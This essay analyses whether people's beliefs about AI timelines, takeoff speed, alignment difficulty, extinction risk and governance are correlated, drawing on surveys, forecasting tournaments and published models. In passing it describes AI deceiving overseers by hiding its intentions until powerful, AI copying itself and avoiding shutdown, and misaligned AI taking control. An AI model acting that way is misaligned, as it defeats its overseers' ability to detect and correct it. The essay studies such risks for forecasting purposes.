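In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. These respondents are much closer to the group that Heninger was suspicious about.

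The median respondent estimated a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The AGI year and the risk estimate correlated at −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates.

With 59 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.48 to just above zero. Some of the noise came from the question's wording, which respondents interpreted differently. One put the risk of extinction alone below 10% and most of the remaining risk on disempowerment, which they said might not even make the future bad. Another counted a future as disempowerment only if it preserved few or none of our values. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different numbers, which weakens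 any correlation with timelines.

The choice of participants probably weakens it further, because people who see little danger in AI seldom attend such a meeting. In this invented example, 1,000 people are divided by whether they expect AGI soon and whether they think the risk is high:

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 350 | 150 |
| AGI late | 150 | 350 |

The correlation is 0.4. Now suppose that one in five of those who see a high risk attends the meeting, but only one in fifty of those who see a low risk:

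| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 70 | 3 |
| AGI late | 30 | 7 |

Among the 110 who attend, the correlation is only 0.24. Nobody has changed their mind, but 91% of attendees think the risk is high, so there is little variation in views on risk for timelines to predict.

Selection by timelines has a similar effect. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to make a career of preparing for it, and no one at the summit gave a year later than 2045. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median year was 2047. The link between early dates and high risk could therefore be stronger than 0.25 across all AI researchers.

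Social influence could have the opposite effect. People at the summit know one another and read the same essays, and the organisers circulated memos before the meeting. If they learned from each other that short timelines and high risk go together, the correlation could be stronger among them than among outsiders. A single survey of attendees can't separate these effects.

### Machine-learning researchers and near-duplicate questions

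The three pairs of questions that Heninger spot-checked in the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers all had timelines on one side. The survey used the term "high-level machine intelligence", which means roughly what AGI means here. Heninger compared

- the year by which it is as likely as not with the chance that technological progress will be ten times faster two years after it arrives;
- the chance that it arrives within 20 years with the chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of its arrival;
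- the chance that it arrives within ten years with the chance of human extinction because we lose control of it.

None of them "looked correlated", and Heninger gave no coefficients. This is good evidence against a strong correlation but weak evidence against a modest one, because a correlation of 0.2 is hard to see in a scatter plot, especially when most people give round numbers. It also doesn't cover most of Heninger's list, including the questions about governance and the fragility of values.

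Anyone who repeats the exercise with more questions will have to watch for pairs that are nearly the same. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its later surveys explains that the survey asked everyone who completed it about outcomes like extinction in two different ways, drawn from four precise wordings. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. This agreement makes the 5% figure more credible, but a correlation between two such wordings would show only that people answer consistently, not whether they hold unrelated beliefs together.

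Near-duplicate questions can create the appearance of a general factor. Suppose a survey has nine questions. Four are versions of "is AI dangerous?" and correlate with one another at 0.7, while the other five are unrelated to everything. The first principal component would then explain (1 + 3 × 0.7)/9, or 34%, of the variation. That is not far from the 44% in Cullen's survey of political opinion, even though the four correlated questions all measure one belief. In Field's network, "risks are overstated" and "researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" are near-duplicates, with one reversed.

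### Gloom about several dangers at once

Surveys about less closely related dangers are a better way to look for general pessimism. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the risks from AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the estimates were "highly correlated across topics", and that people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher ones for the other two. The announcement doesn't give a figure for the correlation.

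Heninger's theory predicts this kind of result. The likelihood of a nuclear war has little to do with whether engineers can control an AI, though a person could have reasons to connect the three dangers, such as believing that civilisation recovers badly from large shocks or that AI will help people make biological weapons.

Some of the correlation must come from combining two different groups. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and the specialists gave higher estimates on every topic. The two groups also came from different social circles. About 42% of the specialists and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes such dangers very seriously.

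People also differ in how they express small chances as numbers. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of 163 people in the tournament gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, and ten of 161 did the same for nuclear extinction. Grilo supposes they meant "astronomically low". Even without the zeros, the 95th percentile forecast of annual AI risk was 489,000 times the 5th percentile forecast.

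Suppose two people both think extinction from AI and from nuclear war very unlikely, but one habitually writes 1% for "very unlikely" and the other writes one in a million. Across many such people, answers for the two dangers will correlate even though everyone holds the same views. The effect could be large. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed out that in a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, since specialists mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

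Another result from the tournament counts against a general pessimism that affects every forecast. The forecasters who were most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Their disagreement may really be confined to the distant future. Or temperament may have more influence when there is less evidence, in which case a general factor would show up in forecasts for 2100 but hardly at all in forecasts for next year.

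*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. It is therefore unlikely that the groups disagreed because one hadn't heard the other's arguments.

### Forecasts that have come due

The 2025 AI Digest survey collected predictions from 421 people about what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Most forecasts about AI cannot be checked yet, but Epoch AI has compared these with what happened.

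Respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on tests of AI ability, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most people would predict this correlation, but neither belief requires the other. Epoch AI points out that a person can have long timelines because they think test scores are a poor guide to real progress, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AGI to take decades, disagrees with Eli Lifland, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, largely about how well test scores reflect real progress.

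Neither group was noticeably more accurate. On the tests of AI ability, people with later timelines had an average score of 0.059, and people with earlier timelines had an average of −0.014. This difference is small compared with the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The results therefore provide very little evidence about which cluster to trust, and a year of test scores may also be a poor guide to who is right about 2040.

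AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and the sample was far from typical. Half of the respondents expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Few real sceptics took part, so the survey compared people with short timelines to people with somewhat longer ones.

### How much of the variation is disagreement

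In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation in their forecasts. The other half, which a list of best guesses would leave out, was each expert's own uncertainty across a wide range of outcomes.

A correlation between experts' best guesses measures only how they disagree with each other, not how uncertain each of them is. Two experts with opposing best guesses may each think the outcome the other expects has a fair chance of happening. Suppose that best guesses on two questions correlate at 0.5, that half of the total variation on each question comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and that an expert's uncertainty about one question is unrelated to their uncertainty about the other. If we draw one outcome per question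 at random from each expert's range, the outcomes correlate at only 0.25.

The panel questions the same people repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth round, in 2026, covered both AGI timelines and AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists were first asked about the effect on society in summer 2025. Once a panel has asked both questions more than once, researchers can check whether the people who revise one answer also revise the other, which they can't do with a one-off survey.

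### Where opposing arguments part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons people give for their views on AI's effects, which correlations can't show. Their source was 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often concern AI. They used several language models to break down what each guest said about AI's effects into conclusions and supporting premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

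On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and kept the pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other. The models then identified where the arguments in each pair clashed and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
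|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Forecasts and causal claims account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, well above their share of the premises. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The models traced four of their other disagreements to that one.

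A case like this supports the idea of a shared premise, since the answers to several other questions follow from one belief about gradual progress. But a shared premise explains only some of the disagreement. Of 19,499 disagreements about existential risk, the models classed 12,761 as roots, or about 1.7 for each pair of arguments that disagreed on anything. So even two individual arguments often differ on more than one separate point, and Joshi's question about how one side could be wrong on all of them still arises.

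The guests don't seem to have all repeated the same argument either. When Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments by the causal story they relied on, they found more than thirty stories on each side. One of the main pessimistic stories, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers. This variety could mean that many people reached the same conclusion independently, or that they began with the conclusion and each found their own way to defend it.

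The study measures what people say in interviews and doesn't explain why they argue as they do. A guest who copied a friend's forecast would look the same as one who worked it out. The models also had to supply unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions, and speakers leave values unstated more often than forecasts. If the models missed some of those values, the study understates how much of the dispute is moral. Its results describe disagreements between arguments and can't show whether someone's view on one question predicts their view on another.

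### How large the correlations are

The measured correlations are smaller than the original suspicion suggests. Among mostly academic AI experts, the linked statements in Field's network correlate at 0.25 or more, but those statements are related in content. Among AI safety leaders, the correlation between timelines and risk has a magnitude of 0.25. If both questions had yes-or-no answers that split people evenly, a correlation of 0.25 would let someone who knew one answer guess the other correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is far too small an improvement to infer a person's whole worldview from one opinion.

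A correlation of this size could arise without much copying. In Hedden's model, with independent thinkers who are right 60% of the time, it would appear if about a quarter of the population followed one of two completely opposed leaders. A modest shared premise would explain it equally well.

Cullen found that answers to nine political questions, chosen to have little to do with one another, typically correlated at about 0.37. The tournament's forecasts for AI, biological and nuclear risk come closest to that kind of test. Their correlation is reportedly high, but it covers two very different groups of forecasters and several kinds of danger, most of them unrelated to AI alignment. For people who work on AI safety, the leaders' survey gives a figure for only one pair of beliefs, while Heninger's nine questions form 36 pairs.

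## Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty

There are good reasons for some of the beliefs on Heninger's list to be correlated. In the top-voted reply to Heninger's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that timelines, takeoff speeds and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated". Short timelines leave the world less time to prepare for AGI, and a fast takeoff leaves people less time to react and correct mistakes. He was a little surprised that people's views on the three were not more correlated already.

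Leogao defended the correlation. Like some other commenters, leogao saw a single picture of AI behind many of the nine questions, and added that having many separate arguments does not make most combinations of answers coherent. But leogao's own answers were mixed, and only six of the nine were pessimistic. Leogao did not expect teaching values to an AI to be hard, thought simple failures would come before catastrophic ones, and considered good governance fairly easy to design, though hard to enforce.

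Richard Korzekwa, a co-author of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, suggested a premise that could produce much of the pessimistic package. It is that AGI is an "attractor state", into which current research will fall by default and with little warning. Someone who believes this has reason to expect short timelines and a fast takeoff, and to think that alignment and coordination will be hard. Korzekwa was less sure why the premise should go with four other beliefs:

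- Warning signs will not improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Somebody will put huge resources into AGI, even against serious efforts to prevent it.
- Narrower AI systems make no strategic difference.
- Computing power will keep getting cheaper at about the usual rate.

Kokotajlo agreed that these beliefs should correlate only mildly with timelines and takeoff, and proposed measuring the correlations to see how much general pessimism biases people. The belief about computing power is a poor test of this bias, because cheaper computing brings AGI closer in any forecast that depends on available computing power. The other three beliefs would be better tests.

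### A premise about automated research

A more specific premise is that AI will soon automate AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that much of AI research is software engineering, so a model that automates software engineering speeds up the work on its own successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues from preliminary evidence that better software alone could compress years of progress into months or less. Faster research before AGI would make it arrive sooner, and faster research afterwards would speed up takeoff.

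Suppose that people differ in their credence h that this will happen, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each person's other two credences are

short timelines = 0.3 + 0.5h + noise

fast takeoff = 0.2 + 0.5h + noise,

where each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent of everything else. Apart from the noise, someone certain that AI will soon automate research is 80% confident of short timelines and 70% confident of fast takeoff. Someone certain that it won't is 30% and 20% confident.

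Differences in h contribute 0.5² × 0.2² = 0.01 to the variance of each credence, and the noise contributes 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.02. The covariance comes only from h and is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01. The correlation is therefore 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. Nobody in this population has copied anyone's view of timelines or takeoff, and among people with the same h the correlation is zero.

The correlation depends on how much people disagree about the premise. If the standard deviation of h were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the correlation would fall to 0.2. Specialists may therefore show a weak correlation, such as the −0.25 between AGI dates and risk among AI safety leaders, simply because they largely agree on the premise that links the two beliefs.

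A survey would also have to measure h accurately. If the random error in people's reported h were as large as the real differences in h between them, holding reported h fixed would reduce the correlation only from 0.5 to 0.33.

### Whether a slow takeoff comes sooner

Heninger cited Paul Christiano as someone who seems to think that short timelines and fast takeoff are negatively correlated. In a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. On this view, a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world *sooner*, because AI systems somewhat short of AGI are already useful. They attract investment and speed up research, so AGI arrives earlier.

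Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this way of putting it disingenuous in a line-by-line reply (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have its large impact later, counting from today, and that the impact comes "sooner" only relative to the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, which depends on one's theory of how intelligence scales.

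Christiano's claim is about cause and effect for a given difficulty of building AGI. Yudkowsky's objection compares worlds in which the difficulty differs. Both can be right, as these invented arrival dates show:

| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | 2030 | 2033 |
| AGI is hard to build | 2045 | 2050 |

In each row, AGI comes sooner with a gradual takeoff, as Christiano says. But the more computing AGI requires, the more gradually developers will approach it, so gradual takeoffs should be more common when AGI is hard to build. Suppose the two rows are equally likely, and takeoff is sudden in 80% of easy worlds and gradual in 80% of hard ones. The average date for AGI is then about 2036 with a sudden takeoff and 2042 with a gradual one.

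Kokotajlo accepted the causal claim but thought it too weak to reverse the overall correlation. He also recalled Christiano saying that if AGI came by 2030, the takeoff would probably be "crazy fast". If he remembers correctly, he and Christiano disagree much less than Heninger's summary suggests.

The correlation between people's *opinions* on timelines and takeoff speed depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree mainly about how hard AGI is to build, people who expect short timelines will also tend to expect fast takeoff. If they agree about that but disagree about how useful the systems before AGI will be, people who expect short timelines will tend to expect slow takeoff.

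The two kinds of disagreement can also cancel out. In the earlier example, suppose people also differ in their credence g that systems short of AGI will be very useful, independently of h and again with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each additional point of g raises their credence in short timelines by half a point and lowers their credence in fast takeoff by half a point. The covariance is then 0.01 − 0.01, so the correlation is zero even though everyone reasons correctly from both premises. Comparing the sign of the correlation with the logically expected sign therefore helps little for this pair.

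People also use "takeoff" to mean different things. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen calls the concepts of fast and slow takeoff "very unclear" and wishes that arguments in AI safety relied on them less. Christiano defines takeoff in terms of the economy, but Yudkowsky expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives a median of four years from AGI to AI that surpasses the greatest human experts in most fields, but ten years from AGI to AI doing half of knowledge work. Someone with these estimates could therefore seem to believe in fast takeoff when asked about capabilities and slow takeoff when asked about jobs.

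### What recent models imply

Participants in the dispute have since turned to quantitative models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, first estimates when AI will fully automate coding, by extrapolating the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. It then simulates how quickly AI acquires "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how much this accelerates further progress.

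An important quantity in this model is b, the ratio of the time each doubling of the research speed-up takes to the time the previous doubling took, if only research taste improves. When b is below 1, progress keeps accelerating, and a value below 0.7 means very strong feedback. In the simulations, b was below 0.7 in 17% of all runs and in 35% of the runs where superhuman coding arrived in 2027. Very strong feedback is therefore about twice as likely in this model when superhuman coding arrives very early.

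The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the connection. Some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after AI takes over coding, which is the same structure as in the example with h. The modellers also assumed that the speeds at which AI improves at coding and at research taste are correlated, so the model's output can't be evidence for that correlation.

In 2022 Kokotajlo stated that short timelines and fast takeoff go together, but in the model's December 2025 write-up he was no longer sure, because if AGI takes longer to arrive, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then and takeoff might be extremely fast. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had argued similarly that short timelines with slow takeoff are the safest combination. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the best case for Altman's position,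 without fully endorsing it. It adds that coordination may be easier now, while there are only a few leading developers, all Western and most concerned about AI risk.

The forecasters' revisions allow a small test of how closely the two beliefs are connected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project published another update in the summer.

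| Revision | Date of automated coding | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, compared with the *AI 2027* model | 3 to 5 years later | Slower |
| Early 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | Slightly faster for Kokotajlo |
| Summer 2026 | Slightly sooner | Somewhat slower |

The timeline and takeoff forecasts moved together twice, but partly for different reasons. In December 2025 the dates moved later mainly because the older model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. Takeoff slowed mainly because the group had a new method of estimating the feedback after that point. In the summer the forecasts moved in opposite directions. The group had begun to model the training that developers must do before they benefit from a software improvement, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

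A general mood would not explain this last revision well, because one forecast became more alarming and the other less so. But the revision is evidence about only a few people, who use an explicit model that requires them to consider each quantity separately. People who forecast by intuition may revise less selectively.

### Time to correct mistakes

A fast takeoff raises p(doom) if it leaves too little time for alignment work. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a year during takeoff is more useful than a year before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments usually regulate a technology only after it appears. One commenter estimated that a year during takeoff is ten times as useful for alignment research.

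Suppose takeoff starts in T years and lasts for τ years, and that a year of takeoff is worth w ordinary years. The useful time is then

T + wτ.

If a year of takeoff is worth ten ordinary years, a takeoff that starts in ten years and lasts three months gives 12.5 useful years. One that starts in six years and lasts two years gives 26. The earlier, slower takeoff gives more useful time whenever a year of takeoff is worth more than about 2.3 ordinary years. Above that ratio, short timelines need not make anyone more pessimistic if they come with a slow takeoff.

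Whether the additional time prevents a catastrophe depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment needs five useful years, both cases allow enough time, and if it needs fifty, neither does. Takeoff speed matters only in between, for instance if alignment needs twenty. So someone who is sure that alignment is either easy or hopeless has little reason to let takeoff speed affect their p(doom).

In an interview on AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said he ran into this interaction while writing *AI 2027*. In one of the scenario's endings, a slowdown of a few months is enough to solve alignment. Its authors also tried to write a good ending in which that was not enough, but struggled to make one seem realistic because it required such favourable assumptions about geopolitics. Their difficulty is evidence of how their beliefs fit together, but it is weak evidence about the world, since other writers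 might find different political assumptions plausible.

Time also helps only if people use it. Leogao thought that even a takeoff lasting months or a few years would probably not produce an adequate response. Yudkowsky compared this with Covid, when governments were alarmed but did not hurry to approve vaccines or build more vaccine factories. If they are right, w in the formula is close to zero. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky may still hold both beliefs, but can't cite the speed of takeoff as the reason for the danger.

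Even a real connection may have only a modest effect on p(doom). Suppose two people agree about how dangerous the future is if some claim A is true and how dangerous it is if A is false, but have different credences in A. Their values of p(doom) then differ by

(difference in credence in A) × (P(doom | A) − P(doom | not A)).

Alexander estimates that p(doom) is 20 percentage points higher with a rushed, mediocre alignment team than with an excellent one that has years to work and plenty of computing power. By that estimate, someone whose confidence that alignment work will be rushed rises from 30% to 60% should raise p(doom) by 6 percentage points, which is substantial but far too small a change to turn an optimist into a pessimist.

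### Whether alignment is harder if AGI comes soon

People who expect AGI soon may reasonably doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time, but a short deadline doesn't make the problem itself harder. Heninger's questions are about how hard it would be to give an AI values and make it corrigible. Answers to "Will we solve alignment before AGI?" would correlate more strongly with timelines, partly because they depend on when AGI arrives.

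How timelines affect alignment difficulty depends on what kind of system one expects AGI to be. If AGI comes soon, developers will probably build it with methods much like today's. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike on why that might be good news. Researchers once expected AGI to come from agents trained from scratch to win games, which would have known little about human values. Large language models start with a lot of knowledge about what people want, and by default they don't pursue goals of their own in the world. On this argument, short timelines are a reason to think alignment is easier.

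The AI Futures Project's summer update contains a second argument that points in the same direction. One of its forecasters suggests that poor alignment could delay automated coding, because developers get less use out of a system they can't trust. If alignment is very hard, progress towards AGI may therefore slow down. The forecaster adds that current trends should already reflect this effect to some extent, so the additional delay could be small.

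A pessimist can reply that current methods may produce systems that seem well behaved only while they are too weak to gain anything by deceiving people. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could hide 95% of its intentions would wait to act until it could hide all of them. Good behaviour by early systems would then be weak evidence of how later ones will behave. But this would make alignment hard whenever AGI arrives, so it gives people with short timelines no reason to expect alignment to be harder than people with long timelines do.

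Korzekwa's attractor state argument better connects short timelines with hard alignment, because a field that reaches AGI almost by accident is unlikely to understand what it has built. Someone who holds both beliefs therefore needs a premise like this, and enough confidence in it to outweigh the opposing arguments. Of the pairs in this group, timelines and alignment difficulty have the weakest case for a strong positive correlation.

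### From difficulty to catastrophe

The connection between alignment difficulty and p(doom) is much closer. For the part of p(doom) that comes from misalignment,

P(doom from misalignment) = P(powerful AI) × P(it is misaligned | powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | it is powerful and misaligned).

Harder alignment raises the second factor. If the other two stay the same, p(doom) rises in proportion, so anyone whose p(doom) did not depend on alignment difficulty would need to explain why.

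They could do so if the other factors moved in the opposite direction. Developers who know that alignment is hard may work harder on it. Alexander gives a 50% chance that the first AIs powerful enough to eliminate humanity would want to do so if companies made only the safety effort that normal business incentives encourage, but a 20% chance given their current effort. Visible failures might also persuade governments to intervene. Alexander gives a 50% chance that an AI disaster or near-disaster as alarming as the attacks of 11 September 2001 will happen before AI becomes impossible to stop.

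Yudkowsky expects such reactions to fail, because if one developer held back, another would go ahead. The other factors would then hardly change, and difficulty would lead almost directly to doom. The disagreement is therefore partly about institutions, even when both sides agree on how hard the technical problem is.

### Whether risk estimates followed the dates

If timelines are a major reason for people's p(doom), large changes in timelines should change p(doom) too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates over the past five years. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart.

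The AI Futures Project's revisions would suit this test well, since the dates moved in both directions within a few months. But its December 2025 and 2026 updates forecast dates and takeoff speeds, without a matching series for p(doom). They also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, an assumption the group made explicit in the summer, so they leave out the possibility that alarmed governments slow it down. If a forecaster moved the date earlier and also became more hopeful about regulation, these figures would show only the first change.

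The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel comes closer. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. In the spring round, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. These experts evidently don't treat a more important technology as a bad one, but their optimism was measured only once, so it's unclear whether it fell as they came to expect AI to be more important.

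The next round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The spring round's median AGI date of 2050 provides a baseline for timelines. If the panel answers both questions again, the changes in its forecasts could help show how much p(doom) depends on timelines. The large movements in timelines so far don't settle this.

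### Sceptics and the concerned

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, an older study, examined more directly which beliefs p(doom) depends on. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned specialists. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

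The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4, so a more capable model had indirectly led them to lower their p(doom).

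One of the best cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that these systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, both popular topics in arguments about timelines, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

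Participants could still respond to evidence despite this small figure. To illustrate a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues use a concerned person whose estimate is 25%. The answer has a 20% chance of lowering that estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25%, because someone who expected the evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. A question can therefore matter a great deal to one person and still be unlikely to bring two groups' estimates closer together.

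The source of the gap is clearer in the longer forecasts. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. Even if such AI made catastrophe certain, this difference would make the sceptics 2 points more worried. The groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

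The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out when humans arrived. The groups' estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

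These results fit Kokotajlo's claim about takeoff better than his claim about timelines. Whether powerful AI arrives this century explains almost none of the gap in p(doom), while the speed of change after it arrives seems to explain a good deal. But the concerned participants might have expected powerful AI decades earlier than the sceptics, since the question was only whether it would arrive by 2100. The study was also small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly about the risk, so it can't show how closely these beliefs correlate among AI researchers in general.

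Social influence is another possible explanation. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence, but they could not rule out that people would simply defer to their peers.

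## Governance, openness, AI welfare, misuse and concentrated power

Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are all forecasts about one technology, so a single view of AI can support all three. Those forecasts have a less obvious connection to opinions about regulation, China or the moral status of AI systems. Yet people who follow the debate associate whole sets of such opinions with particular groups.

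### Three scenes and their packages

When aog complained that views on AGI were suspiciously correlated, the same post described three groups as "intellectual scenes". One consists of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, LessWrong, the AI company Conjecture and the campaign groups ControlAI and PauseAI. A high p(doom) and the aim of pausing or stopping AI development unite its members. Another consists of Constellation (a research centre in Berkeley), Redwood Research, METR and the AI developer Anthropic. Its members work on safety techniques for AI much like today's and cooperate with AI companies. The remaining scene formed around Epoch, and aog lists its main ideas:

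- long timelines and a slow takeoff, with explosive growth eventually
- optimism about alignment
- concern that governments will regulate too much
- concern about hawkishness towards China
- the view that AI sentience is likely and AI rights are desirable

These are one observer's descriptions. aog warned that the people seeking a pause disagree with one another on many important questions, as do those working with the labs. Commenters also disputed the boundaries between the groups. One thought that Google DeepMind's safety researchers resemble the Constellation group at least as much as Anthropic's do, and that Anthropic as a whole has very different beliefs and gives little credence to misalignment. Another pointed out that the Epoch scene's positions were new, but the questions mostly came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and LessWrong. A member of the Epoch team did not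 fit the pattern, replying that they had moved towards shorter timelines a few years earlier.

One commenter bet that opinions vary more within the clusters of safety researchers than between them. If so, membership in a cluster predicts individual opinions poorly. Suppose differences between clusters account for a share f of the variation in answers to each of two questions. Those differences can then produce a correlation of at most f between the answers. If the commenter is right, f is below one half, so membership alone can't produce a correlation above 0.5. A cluster can therefore have a recognisable set of beliefs even though many of its members hold only some of them.

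Beliefs in a package can also share a reason. One critic of the usual effective-altruist view of AI risk, whose opinions overlap with the Epoch scene's, considers it arbitrary to prefer human control of the future just because humans are human. Someone who accepts this has a reason to favour AI rights, to fear human disempowerment less and to accept some additional risk for faster progress. The same writer thinks the main danger is that agents with different values, human or artificial, may lack incentives to compromise peacefully, rather than that AIs may have misaligned goals. That premise could also count against hawkishness towards China. Neither premise is a reason to expect late AGI or a slow takeoff, so those beliefs need separate support.

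### Hard alignment and incompetent governments

Pessimists on Heninger's list think both that alignment is hard and that good governance is hard to enforce. The first is a machine learning question about how hard it is to give a neural network the intended goals, and the second is a political question about how well governments can enforce rules. Very little evidence bears directly on both.

The best argument for linking the difficulty of alignment to whether governments will cope is that harder problems demand more of them. If coping means preventing a catastrophe, the same officials might succeed with an easy alignment problem and fail with a hard one. But this link comes from the wording, and asking whether governments can enforce a specific rule would remove it.

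A belief about how societies learn could also connect the two. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, argued in an online exchange that visible harms make governments act quickly, which would allow time for good enough alignment. Tang expected very capable AI by 2035 but was still optimistic about both alignment and governments. Someone who doubts that governments learn this way could reject both conclusions. But the argument is about whether anyone solves alignment in time, not how hard the problem is.

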